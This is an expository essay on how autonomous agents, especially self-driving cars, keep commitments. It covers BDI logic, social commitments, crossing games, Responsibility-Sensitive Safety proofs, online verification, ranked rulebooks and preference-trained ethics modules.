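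Rao and Georgeff's *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991) treats intention as a basic attitude alongside belief and desire (hence BDI). It models the future as a tree whose branches are the courses of action open to the agent. The agent chooses what to attempt, and the environment determines whether the attempt succeeds. The paper also avoids a problem in Cohen and Levesque's logic, where an agent must adopt as a goal anything it believes is inevitable. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, a patient who is certain that a filling will hurt can intend to have the filling without intending the pain. Similarly, a self-driving car could intend to brake hard for a child without intending to throw its passenger forward.

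Rao and Georgeff define three strategies for keeping an intention that *p*:

- A blindly committed agent keeps it until it believes that *p* is true.
- A single-minded agent keeps it until it believes that *p* is true or no longer believes that *p* is possible.
- An open-minded agent keeps it until it believes that *p* is true or no longer has *p* as a goal.

Suppose a car is on its way to a passenger and finds the road to her closed.

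| What happens | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car finds a detour | keeps the goal | keeps the goal | keeps the goal |
| Reports show that no route is left | keeps the goal | gives up | gives up |
| A route is left, but the trip is no longer one of the car's goals | keeps the goal | keeps the goal | gives up |
| The car believes that it has reached her | stops trying | stops trying | stops trying |

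Rao and Georgeff prove that every blindly committed agent will eventually believe that it has achieved what it intends. They assume that no agent keeps an intention for ever, and a blindly committed car may drop its intention only when it believes that it has arrived, so it must eventually believe this. It could never accept that no route was left, because they also assume that an agent believes that whatever it intends is possible. If the passenger is out of reach, the car's belief that it has arrived will be false. To prove that the agent actually succeeds, Rao and Georgeff have to add the assumption that all its beliefs are true, including those about the future, and they admit that real agents would find this difficult.

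For most trips, a sensible designer would choose one of the other strategies or mix them. Rao and Georgeff describe an agent that is open-minded about ends but single-minded about means. A car of this kind would let the passenger change her destination but not reconsider its route at every junction.

Open-mindedness is a weak form of commitment, however. If a software update gave more weight to speed and the car lost its goal of waiting behind school buses, an open-minded car could drive on without breaking any rule of the logic. A person who had promised to wait would still be bound by the promise after they stopped wanting to keep it. Even single-mindedness creates no obligation to anyone. The passenger on the closed road appears in the definitions only as part of the goal, so if the car drops that goal too early, under the logic it is a badly designed agent but she has no grounds for complaint.

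### Debts between agents

In the 1990s, the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi and the computer scientist Munindar Singh argued that one agent's commitment to another cannot be reduced to either agent's mental states. Singh's *Commitments in multiagent systems* gives the example of an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. The airline is committed to every ticket holder, but it can't have the goal of getting all of them on board.

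Other researchers had tried to define such commitments in terms of mutual belief, in which each party believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. Singh objects that mutual belief is too fragile. If Bianca has offered to sell Alessia a camera, she is still committed even if one of them doubts the hundredth belief in this series.

Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, writes a commitment as

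C(*x*, *y*, *G*, *p*)

where *x* is the debtor, *y* the creditor, *p* the result that the debtor is to bring about, and *G* the group whose rules apply and which settles disputes. In later versions, the debtor has to bring about the result only if some condition comes true. Whether it has done so is a question about the world and not about anyone's state of mind. If a friend promises Singh a lift to the airport and doesn't turn up, he has violated his commitment, even if he has a good excuse. This is useful when the debtor may be a machine, because an observer can judge that a commitment has failed without knowing whether the machine has beliefs.

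Suppose that at seven in the morning Maria uses an app to ask a robotaxi company for a ride to hospital at eight. Her request does not yet commit the company. Fornara and Colombetti (2002), in *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language*, call the result a precommitment, which the other party can accept or reject and which lapses after a time limit. When the company's software accepts, it creates a conditional commitment:

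C(company, Maria, Maria has paid and is at the kerb at eight, a car takes her to the hospital)

The group is left out here, but it might be the app's marketplace or the state that licenses the company.

*A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* sets out what can happen next. If Maria never comes out, the commitment expires. Once she has paid and is at the kerb, it becomes "detached", meaning the company now owes her the ride unconditionally. The company satisfies the commitment by getting her to the hospital and violates it by calling off the trip. If Maria says she no longer needs the car, she releases the company, and the commitment ends without being satisfied or violated. Either party might also suspend it, for example if Maria asks the car to wait while she fetches a bag.

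If the company calls off the trip at half past seven, before Maria has met the condition, the commitment ends just as if she had released the company. She might reasonably feel that the company has broken its word, since she has planned her morning around the booking. Most philosophers of promising would agree with her, because a promisor cannot release himself. Fornara and Colombetti's model is closer to promising, because only the creditor can cancel. Singh lets debtors cancel whenever they like and leaves any penalty to the group. In his example, a marketplace could excuse a seller whose supplier's factory was destroyed by a tsunami, and punish one who cancelled to get a higher price.

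Either the creditor or the debtor can change during a commitment. Maria could assign the ride to her son, who would become the creditor. The company could delegate it to a taxi firm, but in Singh's 1999 version the taxi firm or the group has to make this change, so the company can't escape the duty just by naming someone else. Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, adds that a debtor who delegates remains ultimately responsible.

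This restriction follows from Fornara and Colombetti's general principle that one agent cannot directly commit another unless it has authority over it. If the car's screen tells Maria that a nurse will meet her with a wheelchair, the nurse is not committed to doing so unless the hospital has agreed to it. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the principle to chatbots that say a colleague will call back.

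The software that accepted Maria's booking bound the company, but only because the company had authorised it to. Singh allows for this: a debtor may become committed through another agent's message together with an earlier communication from the debtor. If the company had made a standing promise to back the panel's "safe to cross" display, the display would bind the company in the same way.

Castelfranchi and Singh disagree about whether the creditor must accept a commitment for it to exist. Castelfranchi thinks the creditor must want the result and accept, and both parties must know this. Otherwise, he worries, an agent could "commit" itself to harming someone. Singh replies that an offer can bind the person who makes it before anyone answers. If he mails a student an offer of a research job, he is committed as soon as he mails it. He adds that the creditor can ignore an unwelcome commitment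 or release the debtor. This is a poor answer to threats, since releasing someone from a threat will not stop him from carrying it out.

Singh's account suits the school bus rule in one respect, because a six-year-old who has never thought about driverless cars can still be a creditor. But Singh also says in his essay that commitments arise from the debtor's own communications, whereas someone else can impose an obligation by decree. The duty to stop for a bus comes from a statute, so on this account it is an obligation to the children and not a commitment. In his 1999 paper, Singh is less strict and allows an agent to acquire commitments by taking on a role. A company that puts cars on Texas roads takes on the role of a vehicle operator there, and the duty to stop comes with that role.

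### The crossing game

In game theory, a commitment can help the party that makes it even if nobody else wants it kept. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can gain by giving up some of its options, if the other side knows it has done so. Heinrich von Stackelberg had earlier analysed markets in which one firm fixes its output first and its rival responds. Game theorists now use the term "Stackelberg leader" for a player who commits first and openly.

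A car approaching a pedestrian at a crossing illustrates both ideas. Each cell below lists the car's payoff first and the pedestrian's second, using illustrative numbers.

| | Pedestrian crosses | Pedestrian waits |
|---|---|---|
| Car goes | −10, −100 | 2, 0 |
| Car yields | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has two stable outcomes in which neither party randomises. Either the car goes and the pedestrian waits, or the car yields and she crosses. Each side prefers the outcome in which it goes first. If the pedestrian knows the car always yields, she gets 2 by crossing and 0 by waiting, so she crosses every time and the car always has to wait.

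Now suppose the car goes with probability *p*, whatever she does. By crossing, she gets on average

2(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 2 − 102*p*

which is less than 0 if *p* is greater than 2/102, or about 2%. A car that people know will go slightly more often than one time in fifty therefore makes waiting her better reply. The threshold depends on how much she minds being hit. If the collision cost her 10,000 instead of 100, a chance of about one in 5,000 would be enough.

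A company would struggle to make this threat believable. Once the pedestrian is in the road, the car loses 10 by going and nothing by yielding. A planner that picks the best option at each moment will brake, and a pedestrian who knows this can safely step out. To make the threat credible, the company would have to program some of its cars not to brake for her, and tell the public it had done so. Human drivers create the same risk without making any threat, because pedestrians know that some drivers are drunk or looking at their phones.

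Adam Millard-Ball's "Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities" (2018) uses a game-theoretic model of yielding at crosswalks to argue that, since self-driving cars will avoid risks, pedestrians will be able to cross in front of them with impunity. This could help cities become more pedestrian-friendly, but the cars' strategic disadvantage would slow them down in urban traffic and might discourage people from adopting them. The conclusion depends on pedestrians being confident that the cars will yield. They would still wait for a perfectly cautious car if they wrongly believed that it sometimes failed to stop.

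Alarmingly, the model also implies that a car pursuing only its own payoff does best by committing to go every time, since it gets 2*p* on average as long as the pedestrian waits. Nobody gets hurt in the model because the pedestrian always waits, but a real pedestrian might step out because she is four years old or isn't looking.

A self-driving car's credible threat not to yield to a pedestrian is a commitment in Schelling's sense but not a moral one. The pedestrian doesn't want the company to carry out the threat and couldn't sensibly demand that it do so. The company would wrong nobody by secretly reprogramming its cars to yield, whereas carrying out the threat would violate its existing duty not to run people over. The threat also fails Searle's condition that the hearer must prefer the promised act. Michael says in *The Philosophy and Psychology of Commitment* that commitments make people's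 behaviour predictable and make others willing to rely on them. The threat would make the car more predictable, but the pedestrian would respond by keeping out of its way rather than relying on it.

A company could commit its self-driving cars to always yield to people crossing in front of them, and it might owe those people this commitment. But the payoffs would be the same if the company had merely found that yielding was cheaper than paying damages. Game theory can explain why a commitment is believable, but it cannot show that anyone is entitled to have it kept.

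### Commitment by readable source code

Schelling's commitments work only if the other side knows about them, and a program can show what it will do by letting others read its code. Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in "Program Equilibrium" (2004). In his model, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move.

Suppose cars from two fleets keep meeting where two lanes merge. If both take turns, each fleet gets a payoff of 3. If both push in, each gets 2. If only one pushes in, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each fleet does better by pushing in, whatever the other does, so without some form of commitment both will push in and get 2. Now suppose each fleet submits this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, take turns; otherwise, push in." The cars then take turns. If one fleet switches to a different program, the other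 will push in, so the fleet that switched can get no more than 2. Neither fleet gains by switching, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium.

Comparing texts is a fragile test, because one extra space in either program would make the cars push in. "Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" (Barasz et al., 2014) instead studies programs that cooperate when they can prove certain facts about what the other program will do. Neither method suits a learned planner well, because nobody can tell how it will behave at a merge by reading its millions of numerical settings. Each fleet would also need assurance that the other's cars were running the published code and not a later update. A pedestrian at the kerb cannot read source code, so she has to rely on somebody who has read it or on what the company says its cars will do.

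### Why a broken commitment is wrong

If the car stops halfway to the hospital and leaves Maria there, the model of social commitments describes the failure exactly. The company owed her a ride, she had met the condition, and the company did not bring about the result. An auditor could establish this from the booking and the vehicle's log, without deciding whether the planner had intentions or whether anyone at the company knew about the trip.

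The record doesn't explain why it was wrong to abandon Maria. Singh says that obligations carry a moral connotation that commitments lack. Suppose a bank robber pays for a ride to the airport and gets in, but the company takes him to the police instead. The record would show a violated commitment, as it does in Maria's case, but most people would say that the company acted rightly. The group's penalties don't explain the difference either, because a marketplace could fine the company in both cases, and the fine would not make it wrong to hand over the robber.

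The formula requires just as little of the debtor. An engineer could replace the company's name with the car's, and the commitment would go through the same states, even though the car has no money for a refund and might not understand a complaint. Scanlon would explain what was wrong in Maria's case by pointing to the assurance the company deliberately gave her, and Gilbert by pointing to a joint commitment between her and the company. Both explanations depend on facts the formula does not contain, such as whether the company knew she wanted to be sure of getting to the hospital.

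## Proofs and simulations of vehicles built to respect constraints

Formal models define what it takes to keep a commitment, but they don't show how to build a car that keeps one. Some engineers prove guarantees about how a car will behave, while others run planners through simulated traffic and measure what happens. Both approaches depend heavily on how the engineers write a rule into the planner, because this determines what the planner can trade away.

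### Constraints, ranked rules and costs

A planner usually compares many possible paths and picks one. A hard constraint excludes every path that breaks it. Ranked rules don't exclude any paths. The planner compares paths on the most important rule first and uses each lower rule only to break ties. With weighted penalties, each drawback adds points, and the planner picks the path with the lowest total.

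Suppose a self-driving car has stopped behind a school bus whose stop arm is out. If the planner assigns a penalty of 1,000 points to passing the arm and 10 points to each second of expected delay, it will pass the bus whenever the expected delay exceeds 100 seconds. Engineers could raise the penalty for passing to a million points, but a long enough delay would still outweigh it. If they instead rank obeying the stop arm above avoiding delay, or make it a hard constraint, the car in this case will stay stopped however long the delay.

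Hard constraints and ranked rules can lead to different decisions when every available path breaks a rule. Suppose a lorry with failed brakes is coming up behind the car, and the only escape is past a school bus with its stop arm out, where the road happens to be clear. A hard constraint against passing the arm would keep the car where it is, while a ranking that put human safety above the stop arm would let it escape. If the engineers had made "never collide" and "never pass the arm" both hard constraints, the planner would have no path left and would need some further instruction.

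Ranking can also be too strict, because a slight improvement on a higher rule outweighs any loss on a lower one. If the top rule were to minimise the risk to people, and driving always added some risk, the car would never drive. Engineers can avoid this by ignoring risks below a threshold, but choosing that threshold is partly a moral question.

### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of limits on driving that the vehicle technology company Mobileye designed so that engineers could prove things about them. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents RSS as an interpretation of tort law's duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The paper starts from five common-sense rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly,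 do not take right of way that others haven't given, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The rule against hitting someone from behind can be written as a formula. Suppose one car follows another along a single lane and neither reverses. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can, and the rear car takes some time to respond and may speed up before it does. Let *v* be the rear car's speed, *u* the front car's speed, *t* the response time, *a* the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, *b* the minimum braking the rear car will apply afterwards, and *c* the hardest braking assumed for the front car.

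During the response time, the rear car travels *vt* + ½*at*² and reaches a speed of *v* + *at*. It then needs a further (*v* + *at*)² / 2*b* to stop. The front car travels *u*² / 2*c* before it stops. The rear car must begin far enough back to stop short of that point, so the safe distance is

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*c*

or zero if this comes out negative. It is enough to compare where the cars end up, because the formula assumes that the front car brakes harder than the rear one. Once their speeds are equal, the gap shrinks until both have stopped, so it is smallest either at the beginning or at the end. If the front car is already standing still and the rear car doesn't speed up, the formula reduces to the ordinary stopping distance that a car needs behind a school bus.

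With both cars at 15 metres a second (about 34 miles an hour), a response time of half a second, acceleration of 2 metres per second squared during it, braking of 4 by the rear car and braking of up to 8 by the front car, the distance is

*d* = 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.06 ≈ 25.7 metres.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a situation dangerous when the gap is smaller than *d*. The rear car may then accelerate by no more than *a* during the response time, after which it must brake by at least *b* until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. It must not set off again while the situation is dangerous. They prove by induction that such a car never hits the one in front. Each dangerous period begins when the gap is just large enough for the rear car to stop in time, and ends when the gap is safe or the rear car is stationary. No crash can happen during one period, and the same argument then applies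 to the next. When several cars are nearby, the planner calculates a limit on its own car's acceleration for each of them and obeys the lowest.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checks a version of this proof with a theorem prover, a program that accepts only valid steps. The paper formalises RSS and proves that cars driving along a lane under its rules do not collide. Machine checking makes a mistake in the algebra unlikely, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are true. The paper also translates the model into Python in a way that preserves the proof, so engineers can simulate the same rules. If they simulate an unverified version and the cars collide, they can use the collision to correct the model.

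If the front car can brake at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the safe distance rises from 25.7 to 28.5 metres. A car following at 25.7 metres could then hit it at about 4.7 metres a second, or roughly 10 miles an hour, without having broken its own rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails in this case and that the rear car has no way to determine how hard the front car can brake. The rear car's estimate of its own braking could also be wrong. If a wet road reduced that braking from 4 to 3 while the front car still managed 8, the rear car would need 36.4 metres.

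A cautious designer could assume that the car in front might stop instantly. That would raise the distance to nearly 40 metres, the same as for a stationary obstacle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who want regulators to set the figures, say that traffic could not flow normally if cars drove like this. Choosing *c* therefore means deciding how much protection drivers owe each other against unusually hard braking. The proof can't settle that question because it holds for any value of *c*.

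### Never causing a crash

When its assumptions hold, RSS guarantees that the car will never cause a crash, but not that it will never be in one. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with other vehicles on every side, cannot ensure that none of them hits it, and it could avoid such situations only by staying parked. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* states the guarantee in these terms, but it also predicts that such cars would still be responsible for accidents, at about a thousandth of the human rate.

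Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that there would be no crashes if every road user kept to the assumptions and responded properly, a situation they call "utopia". But many people on today's roads have never heard of the rules, so a robotaxi passenger has to rely on the narrower guarantee.

That promise depends on what counts as causing a crash. In RSS, a driver who does not respond properly to a dangerous situation is responsible for the crash that follows. Suppose a woman brakes at 10 metres per second squared because a child has run in front of her, and a driverless car that assumed she would brake at no more than 8 hits her from behind. The car kept the required distance and responded properly, so the model gives no reason to hold it responsible. Yet it would be strange to blame the woman, who would probably say that the company should have left more room. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues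 want their definitions to match how people interpret the law, but a formal proof can't show whether they do. That has to be checked against court decisions and surveys.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as an obligation not to drive aggressively combined with a permission to drive assertively. It treats the distinction as social because what counts as aggressive or assertive depends on what a particular society accepts. This seems right, and suggests the same formula might need different numbers in different cities. But the formula doesn't describe a social commitment, because the driver in front appears in it only as a speed and a braking rate.

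### Checking each path before the car drives it

RSS sets limits that apply to all driving. Another approach, called online verification, is to verify each path just before the car takes it. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff argue that engineers can't verify every traffic situation in advance, because no two are the same and even grouping similar ones leaves too many.

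The car has to meet a standard of "legal safety", which *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) defines as never causing an accident even though other road users may do anything the traffic rules allow. The method covers everything a cyclist could lawfully do, so it doesn't need to guess what she will do. *The accident preventers* (2020), the Technical University of Munich's account of the research, explains that the software calculates the positions each road user could reach over the next three to six seconds. Exact calculations would take too long, so the software uses simplified models in which people and vehicles can move more freely than they really can. The calculated area therefore includes every lawful position and some impossible ones.

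This area grows quickly with time, so a car that had to avoid all of it for a whole journey could hardly move. According to another TUM page, the module therefore checks only the first part of the intended path and joins it to a fail-safe path that leads to a safe state, such as a standstill. If the combined path stays clear of everyone else's possible positions, the car may drive the first part. Meanwhile, the module tries to verify the next part the same way. If it can't, the car follows the fail-safe path it already has. As with RSS, if the car is safe at one step, it stays safe at the next.

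Suppose a car is approaching a junction where a van may turn left or right, and the planner proposes driving straight through. The module calculates that the car can advance ten metres and still stop before any point the van could reach, so it allows those ten metres. If the van then pulls across, the car stops on a path the module had verified before the van moved.

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues tested the method in critical urban scenarios recorded in real traffic. According to TUM, they built a virtual environment for these tests from test drives in Munich. The car followed only safe paths, even when the module was paired with a planner that ignored other road users. This test was demanding because a careful planner might have avoided the crashes without the module. Matthias Althoff, who leads the group, said the module did not make the car drive worse. The researchers concluded that the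 method could drastically reduce accidents, which is plausible for accidents that begin with a planner's bad choice.

The assumption that other people obey the law is unreliable. In Austin, five other vehicles passed the same school bus as the Waymo car, and a module that predicted only lawful behaviour would not have accounted for any of them. Children also break traffic rules through no fault of their own. If the predictions left out a six-year-old running from behind a parked car because she shouldn't be there, a car that hit her could still count as legally safe. Engineers could include her, but a car that had to allow for every child on every pavement would often drive at walking pace. Some cities might accept that near schools, but the people who use the method would have to make that decision too.

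A planner can also prepare for an event before knowing whether it will happen. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reactive methods, which intervene once the system has detected or reliably inferred a hazard, from proactive ones, which keep several responses available until the uncertainty is resolved. When a school bus slows down with its yellow lights flashing, a purely reactive car would carry on until it detected the stop arm. A proactive car would slow down enough to stop comfortably if the arm came out, and drive on if the bus moved off again. The system still has to decide when the uncertainty is resolved. Zheng and colleagues give the example of treating another driver's intention as known once its probability exceeds 0.95, and note that the planner's subsequent actions are only as reliable as that estimate.

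### What the car has to perceive first

None of these proofs shows that the description of the scene it starts from is correct. Zheng and colleagues' review of the field found that engineers typically handle physical hazards with formal guarantees, but rely heavily on testing for unfamiliar situations and for hazards that depend on what something means. For example, the distance to the back of a bus is a physical measurement, but responding correctly to the bus's stop arm depends on what the arm means. Even a module with a valid proof that it would reject every path past an active school bus could have accepted such a path in Austin, because the remote assistant gave a wrong answer.

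Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose to deal with perception errors through redundancy, with at least two independent subsystems able to detect any object. They aim for no more than one death in a billion hours of driving. If two subsystems each failed independently in one hour out of 32,000, both would fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. The researchers estimate that engineers can test for a single subsystem's failure rate with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving, which is a feasible amount.

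The calculation depends heavily on the subsystems failing independently. Thick fog can impair cameras and lidar at once, and a lorry parked beside a bus can hide the stop arm from both. If a tenth of each subsystem's failures had a shared cause, both would fail together about once in 320,000 hours, more than 3,000 times as often as the target allows. Engineers therefore have to find out how often the failures coincide, which the proof about planning doesn't establish.

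Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the alternative, testing the whole car, can't establish such a low rate. A system that kills someone once in a billion hours on average has about a 37% chance of killing nobody in its first billion, so even a billion hours without a death would be weak evidence. They put a billion hours at about 30 billion miles, which would take Waymo's fleet about 144 years at the four million miles a week that Waymo reports. Any change to the planning software could introduce a new fault, so the count would have to start again.

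They also doubt that simulation can replace the missing miles. Suppose a simulator predicts one planner's crash rate almost perfectly, and engineers then install a new planner that very occasionally makes a strange manoeuvre, which confuses human drivers and causes them to crash. The simulator may not model how people react to this manoeuvre, because the old planner never made it. Its accuracy with the old planner therefore doesn't guarantee that it will predict the new one's crashes.

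This is a good objection to using simulation to prove that deaths will be extremely rare, but a weaker one to using simulation to find common faults. If a planner tends to stop for a school bus and then drive on, a few hundred simulated buses will probably reveal the fault, even if the simulator models other drivers crudely. Mobileye has a commercial interest in concluding that companies need a formal model, but the arithmetic is sound.

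### Ranking the rules when a lane is blocked

RSS and online verification concern crashes, but a driver has to follow many other rules, and sometimes can't follow all of them. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe how the self-driving company nuTonomy ranked such rules. Each rule assigns every possible outcome a score of zero or more, based on how badly the outcome violates the rule. A rule about speed limits might count the seconds the car spends above the limit, so that a car that has to speed does so as briefly as possible. A rulebook is a set of rules with a ranking, which may leave some pairs unranked.

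One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-ranked rule less. No rule is a hard constraint because, Censi and colleagues reason, sometimes every possible outcome is terrible and the car must still choose the least bad one. Engineers may combine scores in a weighted sum only among rules of equal rank.

The main example is a car with an obstacle in its lane. The car has four possible paths and four rules, against getting stuck, crossing the lane boundary, passing too close to the obstacle, and driving further than necessary.

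| Path | Gets stuck | Crosses the line | Passes too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stops behind the obstacle | yes | no | yes | shortest |
| B: squeezes past within the lane | no | no | yes | second shortest |
| C: crosses the line to pass | no | yes | no | second longest |
| D: crosses the line and swings wide | no | yes | no | longest |

Suppose the rule against getting stuck is at the top and the rule about length is at the bottom. Path A is then the worst, and C is better than D because it is shorter. If the engineers rank staying in the lane above keeping clear of the obstacle, the order is B, C, D, A. If they reverse these two rules, the order is C, D, B, A. If they leave the two rules unranked, neither B nor C is better, and the planner may choose either. When the researchers simulated this with a stationary vehicle as the obstacle, the car stayed in its lane under the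 first ranking and crossed the line under the second.

Now suppose the obstacle is too wide to pass within the lane. Path B is no longer available, and C is best under all these rankings. The car crosses the line because getting stuck is worse, even if the engineers ranked the line above clearance. If a lorry were coming the other way, a top-ranked rule against collisions would make the car wait. The same ranking makes a car cross a double line when it has no time to stop and the other lane is empty. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* gives crash avoidance a similar priority over rules about lane lines, provided that the manoeuvre doesn't cause another crash.

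A stopped school bus also blocks a lane, and a car with only these rules would drive round it. The engineers would have to add a rule against passing an extended stop arm and rank it above the rule against getting stuck. Censi and colleagues prove that ranking two unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank, or adding a new rule below all the others never reverses a preference already in the rulebook. Their proof doesn't cover adding a rule near the top, which can change other behaviour, so the engineers would have to check again how the car behaves around other obstacles. NuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

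In one simulation, the ranking changed which vehicle the car hit. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres a second when two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards it. It could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it could not stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When the rulebook ranked collisions that were the car's own fault as worse, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side of the road.

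Under the second rulebook, the vehicle thus chose a faster collision to avoid being at fault. A company's lawyers might prefer that, but the people in both vehicles have reason to prefer a slower one. There is a case for not swerving into a driver who has done nothing wrong, but a strict ranking puts this above any difference in speed, however large, and it isn't clear that it should. Censi and colleagues say engineers should not settle such priorities. They want national or global regulations to set the ones that concern safety and liability, after a public debate.

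### Dividing risk among road users

Most driving involves small risks, not unavoidable crashes. A car passing a cyclist has to choose how much room to leave her, and moving away from her brings it closer to oncoming traffic. In "An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles" (2023), Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp proposed a planner for such choices. For each possible path, it estimates the risk to each person, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. It then combines four principles in a weighted score: keep the total risk low, protect whoever is worst off, treat people equally, and take account of who is responsible for creating the risk. The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. They studied how it distributed risk in 2,000 simulated scenarios and argued that the distribution was fair.

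These principles can recommend different paths. Suppose a car has three ways of passing a cyclist, with the following risks in arbitrary units.

| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 1 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| Middle of the gap | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Far from the cyclist, at high speed | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

The first path has the lowest total risk, the second is best for the person who is worst off, and the third treats everyone equally. The third is worse than the second for all three people, so equality alone can't be a good reason to choose it. The principle of responsibility may conflict with the others too. If a small boy runs into the road, he creates the risk but is also the person most likely to be badly hurt, and few people would want the car to protect him less.

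Lando Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo objected that some of the planner's principles had been taken out of context and could directly conflict in certain scenarios, according to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026). The planner's weights exist to resolve such conflicts, but they only set how much equality to give up for a lower total. They don't establish that the exchange is fair, and a simulation can only show what follows from them. The planner's estimates of harm raise similar questions, though German law at least prevents designers from weighing personal traits such as age.

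Tolksdorf and colleagues add that the planner estimates every risk from the car's own point of view. A car may calculate with certainty that it can safely overtake a slower vehicle while it is in that vehicle's blind spot, where the other driver has no idea what it will do. Their own planner therefore estimates two risks for each pair of road users, one from the car's perspective and one from the other person's. It can minimise the car's risk (egoistic), the others' risk (altruistic) or the average of the two (collective), while also trying to keep the car to its route and speed.

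They tested it in 683 simulated scenarios, of which 547 were at T-junctions, 71 involved merging and 65 came from recordings of an American highway. They ran each scenario seven times, once with the egoistic setting and three times with each of the others, varying how uncertain other road users were about the car's movements. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one reduced other road users' individual risk scores by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic setting had the worst overall risk. It put the car at much greater risk without consistently making other people much safer than the collective setting did.

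At one T-junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car let the vehicle pass first. Across the T-junction scenarios, the collective car still covered about 52 metres on average, almost the same as the egoistic one. In a merging example, the collective car entered a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, and waited for a larger one when they couldn't. Tolksdorf and colleagues call this a form of self-reflection. That seems overstated, because the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand and the car only multiplied its estimates by that figure.

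The simulation has more serious limits. The other vehicles did not react to the car, so none braked to let it in or took advantage of its caution. The main measure of success was also close to what the collective planner was designed to minimise, so its good score is stronger evidence that the method works as intended than that it would make roads safer. The percentages refer to calculated risk scores, not injuries. The "car's own" risk falls on its passengers, who may not know that the company has chosen to raise it. They might well agree to a small increase that protects cyclists, but a simulation can't substitute for their consent.

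### Training on human preferences

Engineers could ask people which outcomes they prefer and train a system on the answers, instead of choosing principles and weights themselves. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The Ethical Decision Head*. Their module would take over when braking could no longer prevent a collision, then keep the car on course or swerve it left or right.

They wrote 200 scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing. The module didn't drive a simulated car. It received each scenario as a list of 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and how many pedestrians were in each direction, and made a single choice. Two people with no training in ethics compared pairs of outcomes and said which was more ethical. A second model learned to score outcomes from these comparisons, on the assumption that the probability of preferring outcome A to outcome B is

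1 / (1 + e^(−(*R*_A − *R*_B)))

where *R*_A and *R*_B are the two scores. Equal scores mean a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point means about 73%. The module then learned to choose actions with high scores.

Mbrice and colleagues checked the module's choices against a codebook that used a utilitarian rule, under which the correct action was the one that injured the fewest pedestrians. After two million training steps, the module chose correctly in only 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). When the researchers removed the human preferences and trained it directly on a reward they had designed, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They concluded that the raters had favored self-sacrifice over saving the most people, and that the module had faithfully learned this preference.

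The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The 90.3% is the peak of a training curve, while the 42.5% comes from test scenarios, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The module trained on preferences also never swerved left, although that was the correct action in 100 of the 200 scenarios. A preference for self-sacrifice doesn't explain why it would swerve only to the right. Mbrice and colleagues report that the learned score levelled off while the module's actual performance declined, which they attribute to overfitting to noise in the preferences. They also acknowledge that two raters can't represent people in general. The Moral Machine survey, by comparison, collected answers from millions of people.

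Mbrice and colleagues say that part of their reward encodes "hard safety constraints", but they add this part, with a weight of 0.3, to learned preferences with a weight of 0.7. The safety part is therefore a weighted term rather than a hard constraint, and a strong enough preference could outweigh it, depending on how the two are scaled. A company that told a regulator that such a module had hard constraints would be claiming more than its design supports.

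The codebook raises a different problem. Its Kantian rule always counts staying on course as correct, so a module could score perfectly by ignoring the scenario, and the researchers use the rule only to check that their training works. The rule is also a poor version of Kant's ethics, since a driver who swerves onto an empty verge isn't using anybody as a means. An optional penalty in the same design comes closer to Kant, because it applies only when a swerve would injure someone. Better training could bring a module's score on either rule close to 100%, but that would only mean that the module agreed with the codebook, which the company would still have to justify to the people its cars might hit.

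## Experiments with language models and with people

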